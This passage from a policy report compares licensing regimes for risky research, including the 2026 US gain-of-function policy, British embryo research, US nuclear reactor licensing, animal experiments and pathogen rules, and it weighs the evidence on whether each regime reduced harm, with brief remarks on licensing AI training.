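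If the project goes ahead, a committee at the researcher's institution checks it at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify her institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize and report such a change, she can lose the grant and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Her institution can face the same penalties. Each award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which could make a false statement grounds for a fraud claim.

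A panel outside NIH will now examine every uncertain case that someone identifies, and the public will know who is on it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, is therefore partly right that funding agencies will no longer be able to grade their own work. But researchers still make the first judgment, and agencies still look for cases the researchers have missed. The panel may audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers say their work is not covered, but the policy sets no minimum, so it could audit none. The funding agencies also set up the panel, and they make the funding decision after receiving its recommendation.

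### What the policy leaves out

The ban applies only to federal money. A university with federal life sciences funding must look for dangerous work funded from other sources and report it to the government each year, but the policy does not forbid that work. Institutions with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though they are warned that refusing may hurt their chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute. The select agent rules still apply to everyone, but they cover only listed organisms and a few specified experiments.

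The Congressional Research Service has warned that cutting off federal funding could cause displacement, in which regulated work moves beyond the reach of the rules. Researchers might go to countries with looser rules or to private institutions in the United States.

Purely computational work is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist can use federal money to build software that designs a more transmissible virus, although a proposal to make that virus in a laboratory would fall under the policy. The government left this gap knowingly. The biosecurity board had discussed such software by 2022, and the new policy sets up a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. As design tools improve, more of the dangerous knowledge may come from computational work, which the policy mostly exempts.

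Companies that make DNA to order could provide another check, because someone who designs a virus on a computer usually has to buy its genetic material. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of these orders. The government has since introduced a screening policy, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that this policy also depends on federal funding, and that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers.

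### Supporters, opponents and the missing guidance

Some scientists had wanted a ban for years. Richard Ebright told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that the risks of gain-of-function research almost always outweigh the benefits. Kevin Esvelt worried less about a laboratory leak than about researchers publishing instructions that others could follow. In 2021 he implored scientists to stop trying to find or make viruses that could cause a pandemic. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya welcomed the policy as the first explicit prohibition.

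Senator Paul and other supporters of tougher limits also want a law that a later president could not simply replace. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* backs the Risky Research Review Act, which a Senate committee approved 11 to 2. The act would create a board to decide whether agencies may fund high-risk research. Its vote would bind the agencies, while the new review body's recommendation does not.

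The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could prevent and treat illness.

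Lipsitch has supported tighter controls for over a decade, but he said agencies could implement the policy in ways that ranged from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, saying the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on infectious disease research. She also pointed out that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it.

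The suspensions under the 2025 order partly support the worry about breadth. NIH had 40 projects on hold when the new policy came out, and about half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese version of a *Science* article (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

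According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), those projects will stay on hold until NIH issues its own guidance and the review body exists. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the body and until November 17 to publish guidance. A week after the second deadline, Harvard Medical School's running list for researchers, *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, still listed the policy under future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. NIH did publish its instructions on DNA screening on November 13. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees, but as of late November they were still waiting for NIH to tell them what standards to apply.

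## What changes when the licensing body is independent of the researchers?

For half a century, NIH has judged the danger of research that it also funds. Britain gave the licensing of experiments on human embryos to a separate regulator, and in 1974 Congress broke up an arrangement like NIH's for nuclear power. Neither new licensing body had a duty to promote the work it licensed. Britain's embryo regulator has kept a good deal of support among the scientists it licenses, while Congress and the White House have told the American nuclear regulator to work faster.

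The embryo rules protect the embryo, so they are weak evidence about how to prevent disasters. Reactor licensing is closer to the AI case because it protects the public from rare but severe accidents.

### A committee and an attempted ban

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Because IVF fertilizes eggs outside the body, it also gave scientists embryos to study. In 1982 the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. According to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, the committee took evidence from about 300 experts and organizations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, but never published this evidence or explained how it affected its recommendations.

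The committee reported in July 1984. A majority wanted research to continue under "stringent controls", including a new statutory licensing authority, as The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human* recounts. The committee also proposed a 14-day limit on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory. Around then, the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* Warnock valued a number that was easy to enforce, because "everyone can count up to 14", as she said in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026).

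At first, most of the members who spoke in either chamber of Parliament opposed embryo research altogether, and in December 1984 Enoch Powell introduced a bill to ban it. The bill passed its first major vote in February 1985 by 238 to 66. Its supporters were still asking for more debating time that June, according to Hansard (1985), and it never became law. When Ken Hargreaves proposed the ban again in 1986, Hansard records him complaining that opponents had used blocking tactics to prevent even a debate.

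### The researchers ask for a regulator

*The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how scientists responded. Johnson was one of the campaigners, so this is partly an insider's account, though it draws heavily on archives. In 1984 he and two Cambridge colleagues had just begun a five-year program of embryo research, and a ban would have stopped much of it. They wrote to members of Parliament and the newspapers, and allied with an established birth control lobby.

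The Medical Research Council, which funded the researchers' work, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body in 1985. An internal memo from fall 1984 shows that the council had heard the health secretary was worried about pressure for a moratorium and might ask for self-regulation urgently.

The campaigners' best argument was that research would let doctors test embryos for genetic disease before placing them in the womb. Powell did not object to such tests, and this split his supporters. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when people were asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases.

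The scientists' optimism grew quickly under political pressure. Anne McLaren, a biologist on Warnock's committee, wrote in the 1984 report that embryo testing was unlikely to be feasible for a considerable time. In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that it was "almost within the grasp of medical science". She was roughly right, as a London team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancies after such testing in April 1990, five days before the House of Commons voted on whether to allow embryo research.

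The health secretary, Kenneth Clarke, opened that debate by telling members that there was "no law on the subject". According to Hansard, scientists could legally have tried to clone a person, and only their own restraint and the voluntary body's guidelines prevented this. Another minister said the government knew of no embryo research in the country that had gone ahead without that body's approval. The Commons rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193.

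The embryologists had accepted regulation partly because they feared something worse, as Darwin and his friends had in 1875. But they settled for a regulator on which they would always be a minority, which the Victorian physiologists had not done.

### How the authority licenses a project

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which also licenses fertility clinics. The health secretary appoints its members for up to three years at a time. The chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors, people who have worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or people who have funded research on them. Those groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. A member with an interest in an application must declare it and normally cannot take part, a rule the Victorian physiologists' association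 did not have. If the member takes part anyway, the decision has no effect.

A research license covers one project, at one site, under one named supervisor, for up to three years, so it is in effect a permit. Before granting one, the authority must decide whether the work is necessary or desirable for a purpose Parliament has approved, and whether the project needs to use human embryos. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* originally listed five purposes, including treating infertility and understanding miscarriage. Parliament has since added knowledge about serious disease and about how embryos develop.

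The second question is harder for a lay member to judge, so the authority relies on its staff and on outside scientific reviewers. In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to edit genes in embryos donated by IVF patients. She wanted to find out which genes a human embryo needs in its first week. She could not learn this from mouse embryos because some of the same genes behave differently in mice. The authority approved the project in early 2016, on condition that an ethics committee also agreed. The original act would have barred the work unless ministers made special regulations, but Parliament removed that restriction in 2008.

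The authority inspects laboratories, and the act requires its inspectors to have suitable training and experience. Under the 1990 act, a scientist who experiments without a license or lies to get one can go to prison for up to two years. The maximum is ten years for doing something that no license can authorize, such as keeping an embryo past the limit. As with animal experiments, a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

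### Moving the 14-day limit

The law treats the primitive streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day, even if nobody has seen it, so a laboratory cannot keep an embryo longer by arguing that it is developing slowly. For about a quarter of a century the limit hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two groups grew them for 12 or 13 days. Scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, according to *Key Messages*, a briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body.

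In November 2024 the HFEA recommended raising the limit on human embryo research to 28 days. Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the researchers' campaign of the 1980s, reports the decision in *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council recommended 30 days after an inquiry that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Parliament has not changed the law, so the limit is still 14 days.

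In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty, who studies embryos at King's College London, said a longer limit would let researchers observe the stages at which some congenital conditions and miscarriages arise. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, objected that the public hears about these benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most from the change. She thinks scientists exaggerated in the same way when they promised cures from embryonic stem cells.

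Smajdor's criticism would apply however independent the regulator was, because lay members also depend on researchers to explain what the research might achieve. But the HFEA's recommendation is poor evidence of capture. Its members discussed the question at a meeting that anyone can watch online, and they acknowledged the case for waiting, as Thompson explains in *HFEA chief executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*. They also had no power to make the change, whereas NIH could relax the recombinant DNA rules on its own committee's advice.

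The drawback is that useful research may wait years for parliamentary time. Warnock saw some value in the delay. In Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, she argued against an early extension of the 14-day limit and recalled that the six years between her report and the act had given the public time to get used to embryo research.

### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

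The US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1946 with a monopoly on reactors and strict control over nuclear information. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under license and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

These duties soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure it could operate there without endangering the public. The commission kept the report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway.

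Labor unions sued, arguing that the commission had to settle the safety question before construction began, because the commission would find it hard to refuse an operating license once the owners had spent their money. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could leave its final judgment on safety until the reactor was ready to run. In October 1966 a piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

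By the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing much larger reactors, and engineers at its own laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed. Some said so at public hearings that began in 1972. Critics thought an agency that had spent years promoting nuclear power could not judge these doubts fairly.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was one motive, but after the 1973 oil embargo President Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and do it faster.

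### Permission to build, then permission to run

Under the traditional procedure, a company first applies for a construction permit by submitting a preliminary design, an analysis of possible accidents, and information about the site. NRC staff review the application, a separate panel of experts advises on safety, and the commission holds a hearing. When the plant is nearly finished, the company submits the final design and its plans for operation and emergencies. The NRC checks that the builders followed the approved design before it grants an operating license, which lasts up to 40 years and can be renewed.

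The second decision lets the regulator use what it has learned during construction, but it means the owner can lose its investment. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got its construction permit in 1973. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the NRC required better evacuation plans, and the county around Shoreham decided that no plan could work. The plant received its full operating license in 1989, after its owner had agreed to close it. It had cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial service. The unions in the Fermi case had feared that money already spent on a plant would force the regulator to approve it, but at Shoreham that money was lost.

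In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, a combined license that settles most safety questions before construction. The company must then show that the finished plant matches what the NRC approved. A developer who needed separate permits to train an AI model and to release it would run a risk like Shoreham's, though training takes months rather than the years needed to build a reactor.

### Is the NRC too slow?

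Critics think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) fear of accidents has kept a low-carbon source of power off the grid. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of its first design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. By its own account, preparing the application took more than two million hours of labor and cost over $500 million. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, at about $300 until recently, so longer reviews cost them more.

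The critics have a plausible explanation too. Officials who approve a reactor that later fails face congressional hearings, but nobody investigates them for a plant that was never built. Delay also harms people, but the harm is spread out, for instance among those who breathe the smoke from a coal plant that stays open.

Defenders of the NRC reply that the nuclear industry declined mainly for economic reasons. Utilities were already canceling reactors before Three Mile Island, as interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast. More recently, the NRC approved several reactors that nobody built. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their combined licenses in 2012, about four years after the application, but did not open until 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. NuScale's first customers canceled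 their project in November 2023, ten months after the NRC certified the design, because the power had become too expensive.

Some delays are also the applicant's fault. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, another reactor company, saying the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents.

This reply is convincing about the length of reviews but less so about the cost of the rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to plants that were already half built, which made them more expensive. That cost is hard to separate from the cost of bad management, and each side tends to blame the whole overrun on the cause it prefers.

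Independence also didn't make the NRC consistently strict. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the staff let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to wait largely to spare the owner money. An agency that was too slow with new designs could still be too lenient with an existing plant, because the owner loses money every day the plant is shut.

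### The changes of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which had passed Congress with large majorities from both parties. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors by roughly half, made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists, and set a 25-month deadline for some applications that reuse an approved design at an existing nuclear site.

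President Trump went much further in May 2025. In Executive Order 14300, he complained that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, overhaul its regulations, and reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. In a second order, he told the Department of Energy to approve test reactors outside its own laboratories through a pilot program. That puts the department in charge of both promoting and authorizing some reactors, the arrangement Congress had tried to end in 1974. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a public reason.

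Deadlines are a sensible remedy for delay if the agency has enough staff to meet them. The firing is harder to defend as a remedy for delay. Commissioners serve fixed five-year terms so that they can refuse an application the president wants approved. If they expect to lose their jobs for refusing, they are less independent, regardless of their legal status.

The timing problem would be worse for AI. Mark and Scher think a requirement to get permission before training or releasing AI models could survive a legal challenge, but they warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow. Developers could release and replace several generations of frontier models during a review as long as NuScale's.

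### What made independence workable

| | British embryo research | American nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the statute | 14 days, with a list of permitted purposes | "Adequate protection" of the public, which the NRC must define |
| Size of the field | A small number of research projects, plus fertility clinics | Fewer than 100 operating power reactors, plus other users of nuclear material |
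| Expertise | Mostly lay members, with trained inspectors and outside scientific reviewers | Thousands of staff, including inspectors based at every operating plant |
| Money | Mainly fees from fertility clinics, plus public funds | Mainly fees from license holders and applicants |

Both regulators can know every major site they license, as could a regulator that covered only the largest AI developers. But each licensee matters more when there are few of them, and Davis-Besse shows that an agency can know a company well and still give it too much leeway.

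The HFEA and the NRC also both collect most of their money from the people they regulate, and the effects depend on how the fees are designed. Fees from fertility treatment pay for most of the HFEA's work, so it gains little by prolonging a research application or approving a doubtful one. The NRC charges by the hour, so the first company to propose a new technology pays much of the cost of the agency learning about it.

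Technical staff help, but the NRC has far more of them than the HFEA and much more trouble. The statutory limit on embryo research probably explains more of the difference. Parliament decided how far that research could go, and the HFEA has to apply the decision without reopening it for each applicant. Congress never decided how safe a reactor must be, so the NRC has had to work that out itself, and companies and their opponents can contest its answer each time somebody wants to build.

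## Did these regimes reduce risk?

A licensing regime has reduced risk if people or laboratory animals suffer less harm than they would have without it. Comparing the years before and after a law can mislead, because legislators usually act when a field is growing, and accidents may increase under a good law because there is more research. An assessment must also weigh any gain against displacement and lost benefits, such as a vaccine that arrives late because its developers were waiting for a permit. No regime described so far has evidence that meets this whole standard, though some come closer than others.

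### How displacement can reverse a gain

Suppose ten laboratories each carry a small yearly risk *p* of a serious accident, for a total of about 10*p*. A licensing law halves the risk at five of them, but the other five move to places with looser practices, where their risk doubles. The five that stayed now contribute 2.5*p* and the five that left contribute 10*p*, so the total rises to 12.5*p*.

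The licensing agency's own figures would look excellent, since the risk inside its territory has dropped from 10*p* to 2.5*p*.

With these numbers, the law helps only if fewer than a third of the laboratories leave. The total is 9.5*p* if three leave and 11*p* if four leave. The numbers are invented, and moving a laboratory is expensive. Cambridge, Massachusetts, required permits and still attracted a large biotechnology industry. But a pandemic that starts abroad is as bad as one that starts at home, so a country's domestic accident record alone cannot show that its rules worked.

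### Animal experiments

Britain's count of animal experiments is the longest-running count kept by any regime covered here. Hansard (1978) lists the yearly totals from 1878 to 1961, and Hansard's *animals experiments* gives the total for 1975. The latest count is in the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026).

| Year | Experiments or procedures |
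|---|---|
| 1878 | 481 |
| 1881 | 270 |
| 1892 | 3,960 |
| 1910 | 95,731 |
| 1938 | 958,761 |
| 1961 | 3,896,581 |
| 1975 | 5,379,084 |
| 2025 | 2.54 million |

The early figures fit the change in who controlled the licenses. The count fell while the Home Office was refusing certificates, then rose almost tenfold in the decade after the researchers' association began vetting applications. Animal research grew under licensing, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the 1876 act. The modern figure is not quite comparable with the early ones, because 1.22 million of the procedures in 2025 were for creating and breeding genetically altered animals, most of which showed no harmful effects from the alteration.

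The act's purpose was to prevent needless pain, and the number of experiments is a poor measure of pain. In 1958, 366,607 of about 3.2 million experiments required anesthetics, according to Hansard (1960). We can't tell from the total whether the other 89% were too minor to need one, like a simple injection, or included a good deal of unrelieved suffering.

Better evidence comes from *Law and the Laboratory* (2021), which examines the notebooks of two inspectors who visited laboratories in the 1890s. The inspectors were medical men who rarely reported that an animal was suffering, even though they saw many sick and injured ones. But they changed how scientists worked by teaching them what the act required and helping them design their laboratories. After an inspector's memorandum in 1888, the Home Office made antiseptics a condition of licenses for certain procedures, to ease the pain of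 animals recovering from surgery. This rule is one of the few that can be connected to a specific reduction in harm, and it counts against Boddice's view that the act was a dead letter after 1882.

Officials began recording how much animals suffer in 2014. The share of experimental procedures classed as severe, meaning that they greatly impaired the animal's usual health and well-being, fell from 3.4% in 2024 to 1.3% in 2025. Such a steep fall could reflect better care or the end of a few large, painful projects. In the same year, experiments on dogs rose by 9% to 2,889, and experiments on primates rose by 15% to 2,236. The Home Office attributes changes in the total number of procedures to factors including scientific priorities, the economy and new technology.

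Known breaches rarely hurt animals badly. In 2024 the Home Office's inspectors confirmed 146 breaches at 45 establishments, involving 22,204 animals. Most of those animals were in one building where the temperature and humidity controls failed. Breaches caused more than brief, mild pain or distress to only 189 animals, compared with 553 in 2023. In 110 of the cases, inspectors responded only with advice.

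How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly inspectors checked. In 1976, they made 6,086 visits, mostly without notice, according to Hansard. In 2024, they carried out 68 audits, ten of them unannounced. An audit usually takes a full day and may be more thorough than one of the earlier visits, but with so few audits, the inspectorate will depend on laboratories to report themselves.

### Recombinant DNA

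Nobody has traced an illness to the recombinant DNA experiments of the 1970s. By 1978 American laboratories had done more than 250 investigations using the technique, and some of the scientists who had called for the moratorium said the experience had greatly lowered their estimate of the danger.

Scientists also tested the hazard directly. One fear at Asilomar was that a worker might swallow bacteria carrying DNA from a tumor virus. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) examined DNA from polyoma, a virus that can cause tumors in rodents. When injected into mice, the bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at starting an infection. Animals that ate the DNA did not become infected, even at doses at least roughly a thousand times what could infect a mouse by injection. The experiment made that accident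 look much less likely, though it couldn't settle what living bacteria would do in a human gut.

When a hazard is low, it is nearly impossible to measure how much the rules reduced it. Suppose that without the NIH Guidelines, the experiments would have had a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting an outbreak, and that the Guidelines cut that chance by 90%. They would have prevented about one outbreak every 1.1 million years. The record of no known illnesses would have been the same with ineffective rules or no rules.

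The absence of illness therefore doesn't prove either that containment worked or that the caution was foolish. In 1976 nobody knew how dangerous the work was, and strict rules that NIH could relax were a precaution while scientists found out. If Walters is right that the delay was two or three years at most, the burden was moderate. The case for the rules would be much weaker if NIH had kept the original ones after the evidence changed.

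### Dangerous pathogens

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories working with select agents reported 11 laboratory-acquired infections to the CDC, none of them viral. Four occurred in biosafety level 3 laboratories, which handle microbes that can cause serious disease through the air. These figures come from *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a 2015 letter by Fouchier defending the kind of flu research he does. About 10,000 people a year had access to the agents during this period, at an average of 292 laboratories.

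That is a small number of infections, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with, because laboratories did not have to register possession of these agents before 2002. The count is also uncertain, since the Select Agent Program's history lists only three illnesses from workplace exposure up to 2023. Part of the difference may be that an infection without symptoms is not an illness, but this is a guess. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects data on American laboratory accidents, and that some incidents are never reported outside the institution where they happened.

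Fouchier thinks the program probably improved safety practices. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, find this unsupported. They point to the CDC's account of its 2014 accident with a dangerous bird flu virus, in which scientists seemed to base their decisions on the select agent rule. Laboratory workers can comply with a security rule without considering whether their work is safe.

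Congress wrote the law mainly to prevent another deliberate attack. Attacks with laboratory pathogens were so rare before 2002 that even decades without one would be little evidence that the law worked. The controls make it harder to order plague by mail, as Larry Wayne Harris did, but they offer much less protection against a trusted insider.

The evidence about cost is somewhat better. Elizabeth Casman, who led an analysis of the literature on select agents, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002, and three afterwards. Her group estimated that the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold across anthrax and Ebola research. The field still grew, with more papers each year, more authors and more collaborating organizations. But authors also left the field faster than before, which did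 not happen among researchers studying *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the group used for comparison.

The fall from 17 papers to three is an upper limit on the harm done by the rules. Congress tightened the law just as the anthrax letters made biodefense a priority, and a surge of money can itself raise the cost per paper, since it pays for new buildings and for newcomers who take time to publish. Papers are also a crude measure of benefit. Still, background checks, secure storage and inspections cost money, and some of the loss was probably real. *Pathogen Security* describes Casadevall and Relman's concern that the rules could hold back research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to biological threats. An assessment of a security rule should count deaths from any vaccine it delays as well as the attacks it prevents.

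### Gain-of-function research

The public has no reliable count of the work stopped by the reviews or the 2014 pause, beyond the four projects that NIH referred under the 2017 framework. The HHS web page that identified projects that had passed the review is no longer active, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Even a reliable count of stopped projects would not show how much risk fell, because some may have been harmless, while stopping one very dangerous project could do more good than everything else in this history. Measuring what the reviews achieved would require estimating the danger of the experiments they stopped, and the best-known attempts to do this disagree by a factor of about 40 million.

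### The estimate of pandemic risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, gave an illustrative calculation for experiments that create a flu virus likely to be both virulent and transmissible in people. They divided the four infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories by 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They then multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, which is between 5% and 60% according to simple models. The result is a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

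A second set of data comes from NIH's own infectious disease laboratories, which recorded three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work by one person. That rate implies a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker per year.

To estimate the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics had, and would kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. Their paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the 2 million looks like a slip, since their assumptions multiply to about 17 million at the low end. Multiplying the paper's range by the chance of a pandemic gave an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

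They acknowledged that their risk estimate could be too high, because the work usually takes place in laboratories with extra protection and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. They also acknowledged a weakness that makes the infection rate look lower than it is. They had divided infections from one class of laboratory by the laboratory-years of all classes, because separate figures were not public.

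### Fouchier's answer

Fouchier replied that these averages did not apply to his laboratory in Rotterdam. Its workers are vaccinated against H5N1, handle the virus in sealed boxes through airtight gloves, and work in pairs when handling animals. If something goes wrong, they receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. He lowered the risk estimate to account for each safeguard in turn and concluded that a worker would get infected and pass the virus to someone else far less often than once in 33 billion years.

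The table breaks the gap between the two estimates into its parts.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduces the estimate by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the reported infections was viral, and only ten people have access to his laboratory | About 14 | Zero cases in so few laboratory-years could still mean a risk of up to about 0.15% a year |
| Sealed equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
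| Vaccination | About 3 | The accident rate already includes many vaccinated workers, and some strains have no licensed vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Nobody can be sure that a drug will work against a virus that does not exist yet |
| A treated, vaccinated worker sheds less virus | 100 | The factor is probably 5 to 8, and only if someone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | It does nothing if nobody notices the infection |
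| A ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Scientists justified the ferret experiments as a guide to human pandemics |

The two factors of 100 matter most. Fouchier had reasons for them; for example, he estimated that quarantine would cut a worker's contacts over five days from about 100 people to one partner or nobody. He acknowledged that the factor of 10 for sealed equipment and training was an assumption. Removing only these three factors changes his estimate from once in 33 billion years to once in about 330,000 years.

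His decision to multiply the numbers matters more than any one of them. Multiplying makes sense only if each safeguard still works when the others have failed, but a single mistake can defeat several safeguards at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that all three of the CDC accidents publicized in 2014 happened when staff took material out of a secure laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. The people who received it had no reason to put on protective equipment, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine.

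This objection badly undermines the 33-billion-year figure. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone removes live virus by mistake and a person elsewhere catches it. Even if the chance of such an infection spreading is 5%, the lowest estimate, the risk is more than a thousand times Fouchier's estimate. No laboratory has operated long enough to rule out a mistake that rare.

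Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate may well be too high for a laboratory like Fouchier's, because it relies on bacterial infections in more ordinary facilities. Fouchier also says that flu researchers have recorded no accidental or intentional release in more than a century. He adds that nobody knows whether the 1977 flu epidemic came from a laboratory accident, as some scientists believe. Lipsitch and Inglesby answer that laboratories often fail to notice or report infections, and that other scientists have singled out the Netherlands for poor reporting. Neither side is neutral, since Fouchier does this research and Lipsitch campaigned to stop it. Both sides more or less acknowledged this by leaving the final numbers to an independent assessment that the US government had requested.

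Fouchier's argument about ferrets also weakens the case for the experiments. If a virus adapted to ferrets is often harmless to people, its mutations are a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the ferret strains are dangerous to humans. The pandemic risk would then fall by three quarters, but health officials who used the mutations as warning signs would respond to the wrong virus three times out of four.

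### What the estimates imply for the rules

Stopping one such project for a year would prevent between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average if Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, enough to justify even a slow, irritating review process. If Fouchier is right, it would prevent almost none and might delay a useful discovery.

It would take far too long to learn from accident records whether permits reduce the risk of a pandemic. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1% yearly risk of starting one, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's main range. The chance that all ten get through 50 years without starting a pandemic is about 61%. If a new permit system halved the risk, the chance would be about 78%. Fifty years without a pandemic would be the most likely result either way, so it would tell us very little about whether the permits worked.

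The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt a formal assessment can do much better, because the data are missing and people disagree about how much risk is tolerable. Others reply that scientists in many fields assess risks with incomplete data. The second group has the better argument, because a regulator has to approve or refuse the experiment anyway, and a calculation with visible assumptions lets outsiders find the one they think is off by a factor of 100. But the evidence does not establish that gain-of-function rules have made the world measurably safer, or that they have achieved nothing.

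### Comparing the regimes

Embryo licensing provides the clearest evidence that a rule changed what scientists do, because they stop growing embryos at 14 days. How much good that does depends on the embryo's moral status, which can't be determined from accident records. Reactor licensing has more measurable outcomes, but severe accidents are rare, and better engineering would have prevented some of them without a license.

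| Regime | What triggered it | Main influence on the rules | Evidence that it reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | A textbook and a public demonstration | Physiologists, especially after 1882 | Moderate that it changed laboratory practice, weak on total suffering |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' worries about their own experiments | Molecular biologists and NIH | Very weak, because the hazard turned out to be low |
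| Dangerous pathogens | A mail order for plague, then the anthrax letters | Congress, with scientists advising on the list | Weak, with no earlier accident figures and some evidence of higher research costs |
| Gain-of-function research | The ferret experiments, then accidents at government laboratories | The White House, NIH and the biosecurity board | Very weak, because the size of the risk is in dispute |
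| Human embryos | IVF and an attempted ban | Warnock's committee, Parliament and researchers | Strong that scientists obey the limit, but the harm is a moral question |
| Nuclear reactors | Private ownership of reactors, then distrust of a regulator that promoted them | Congress, the industry and the regulator's engineers | Weak to moderate, because inspectors can order repairs but severe accidents are too rare to compare |

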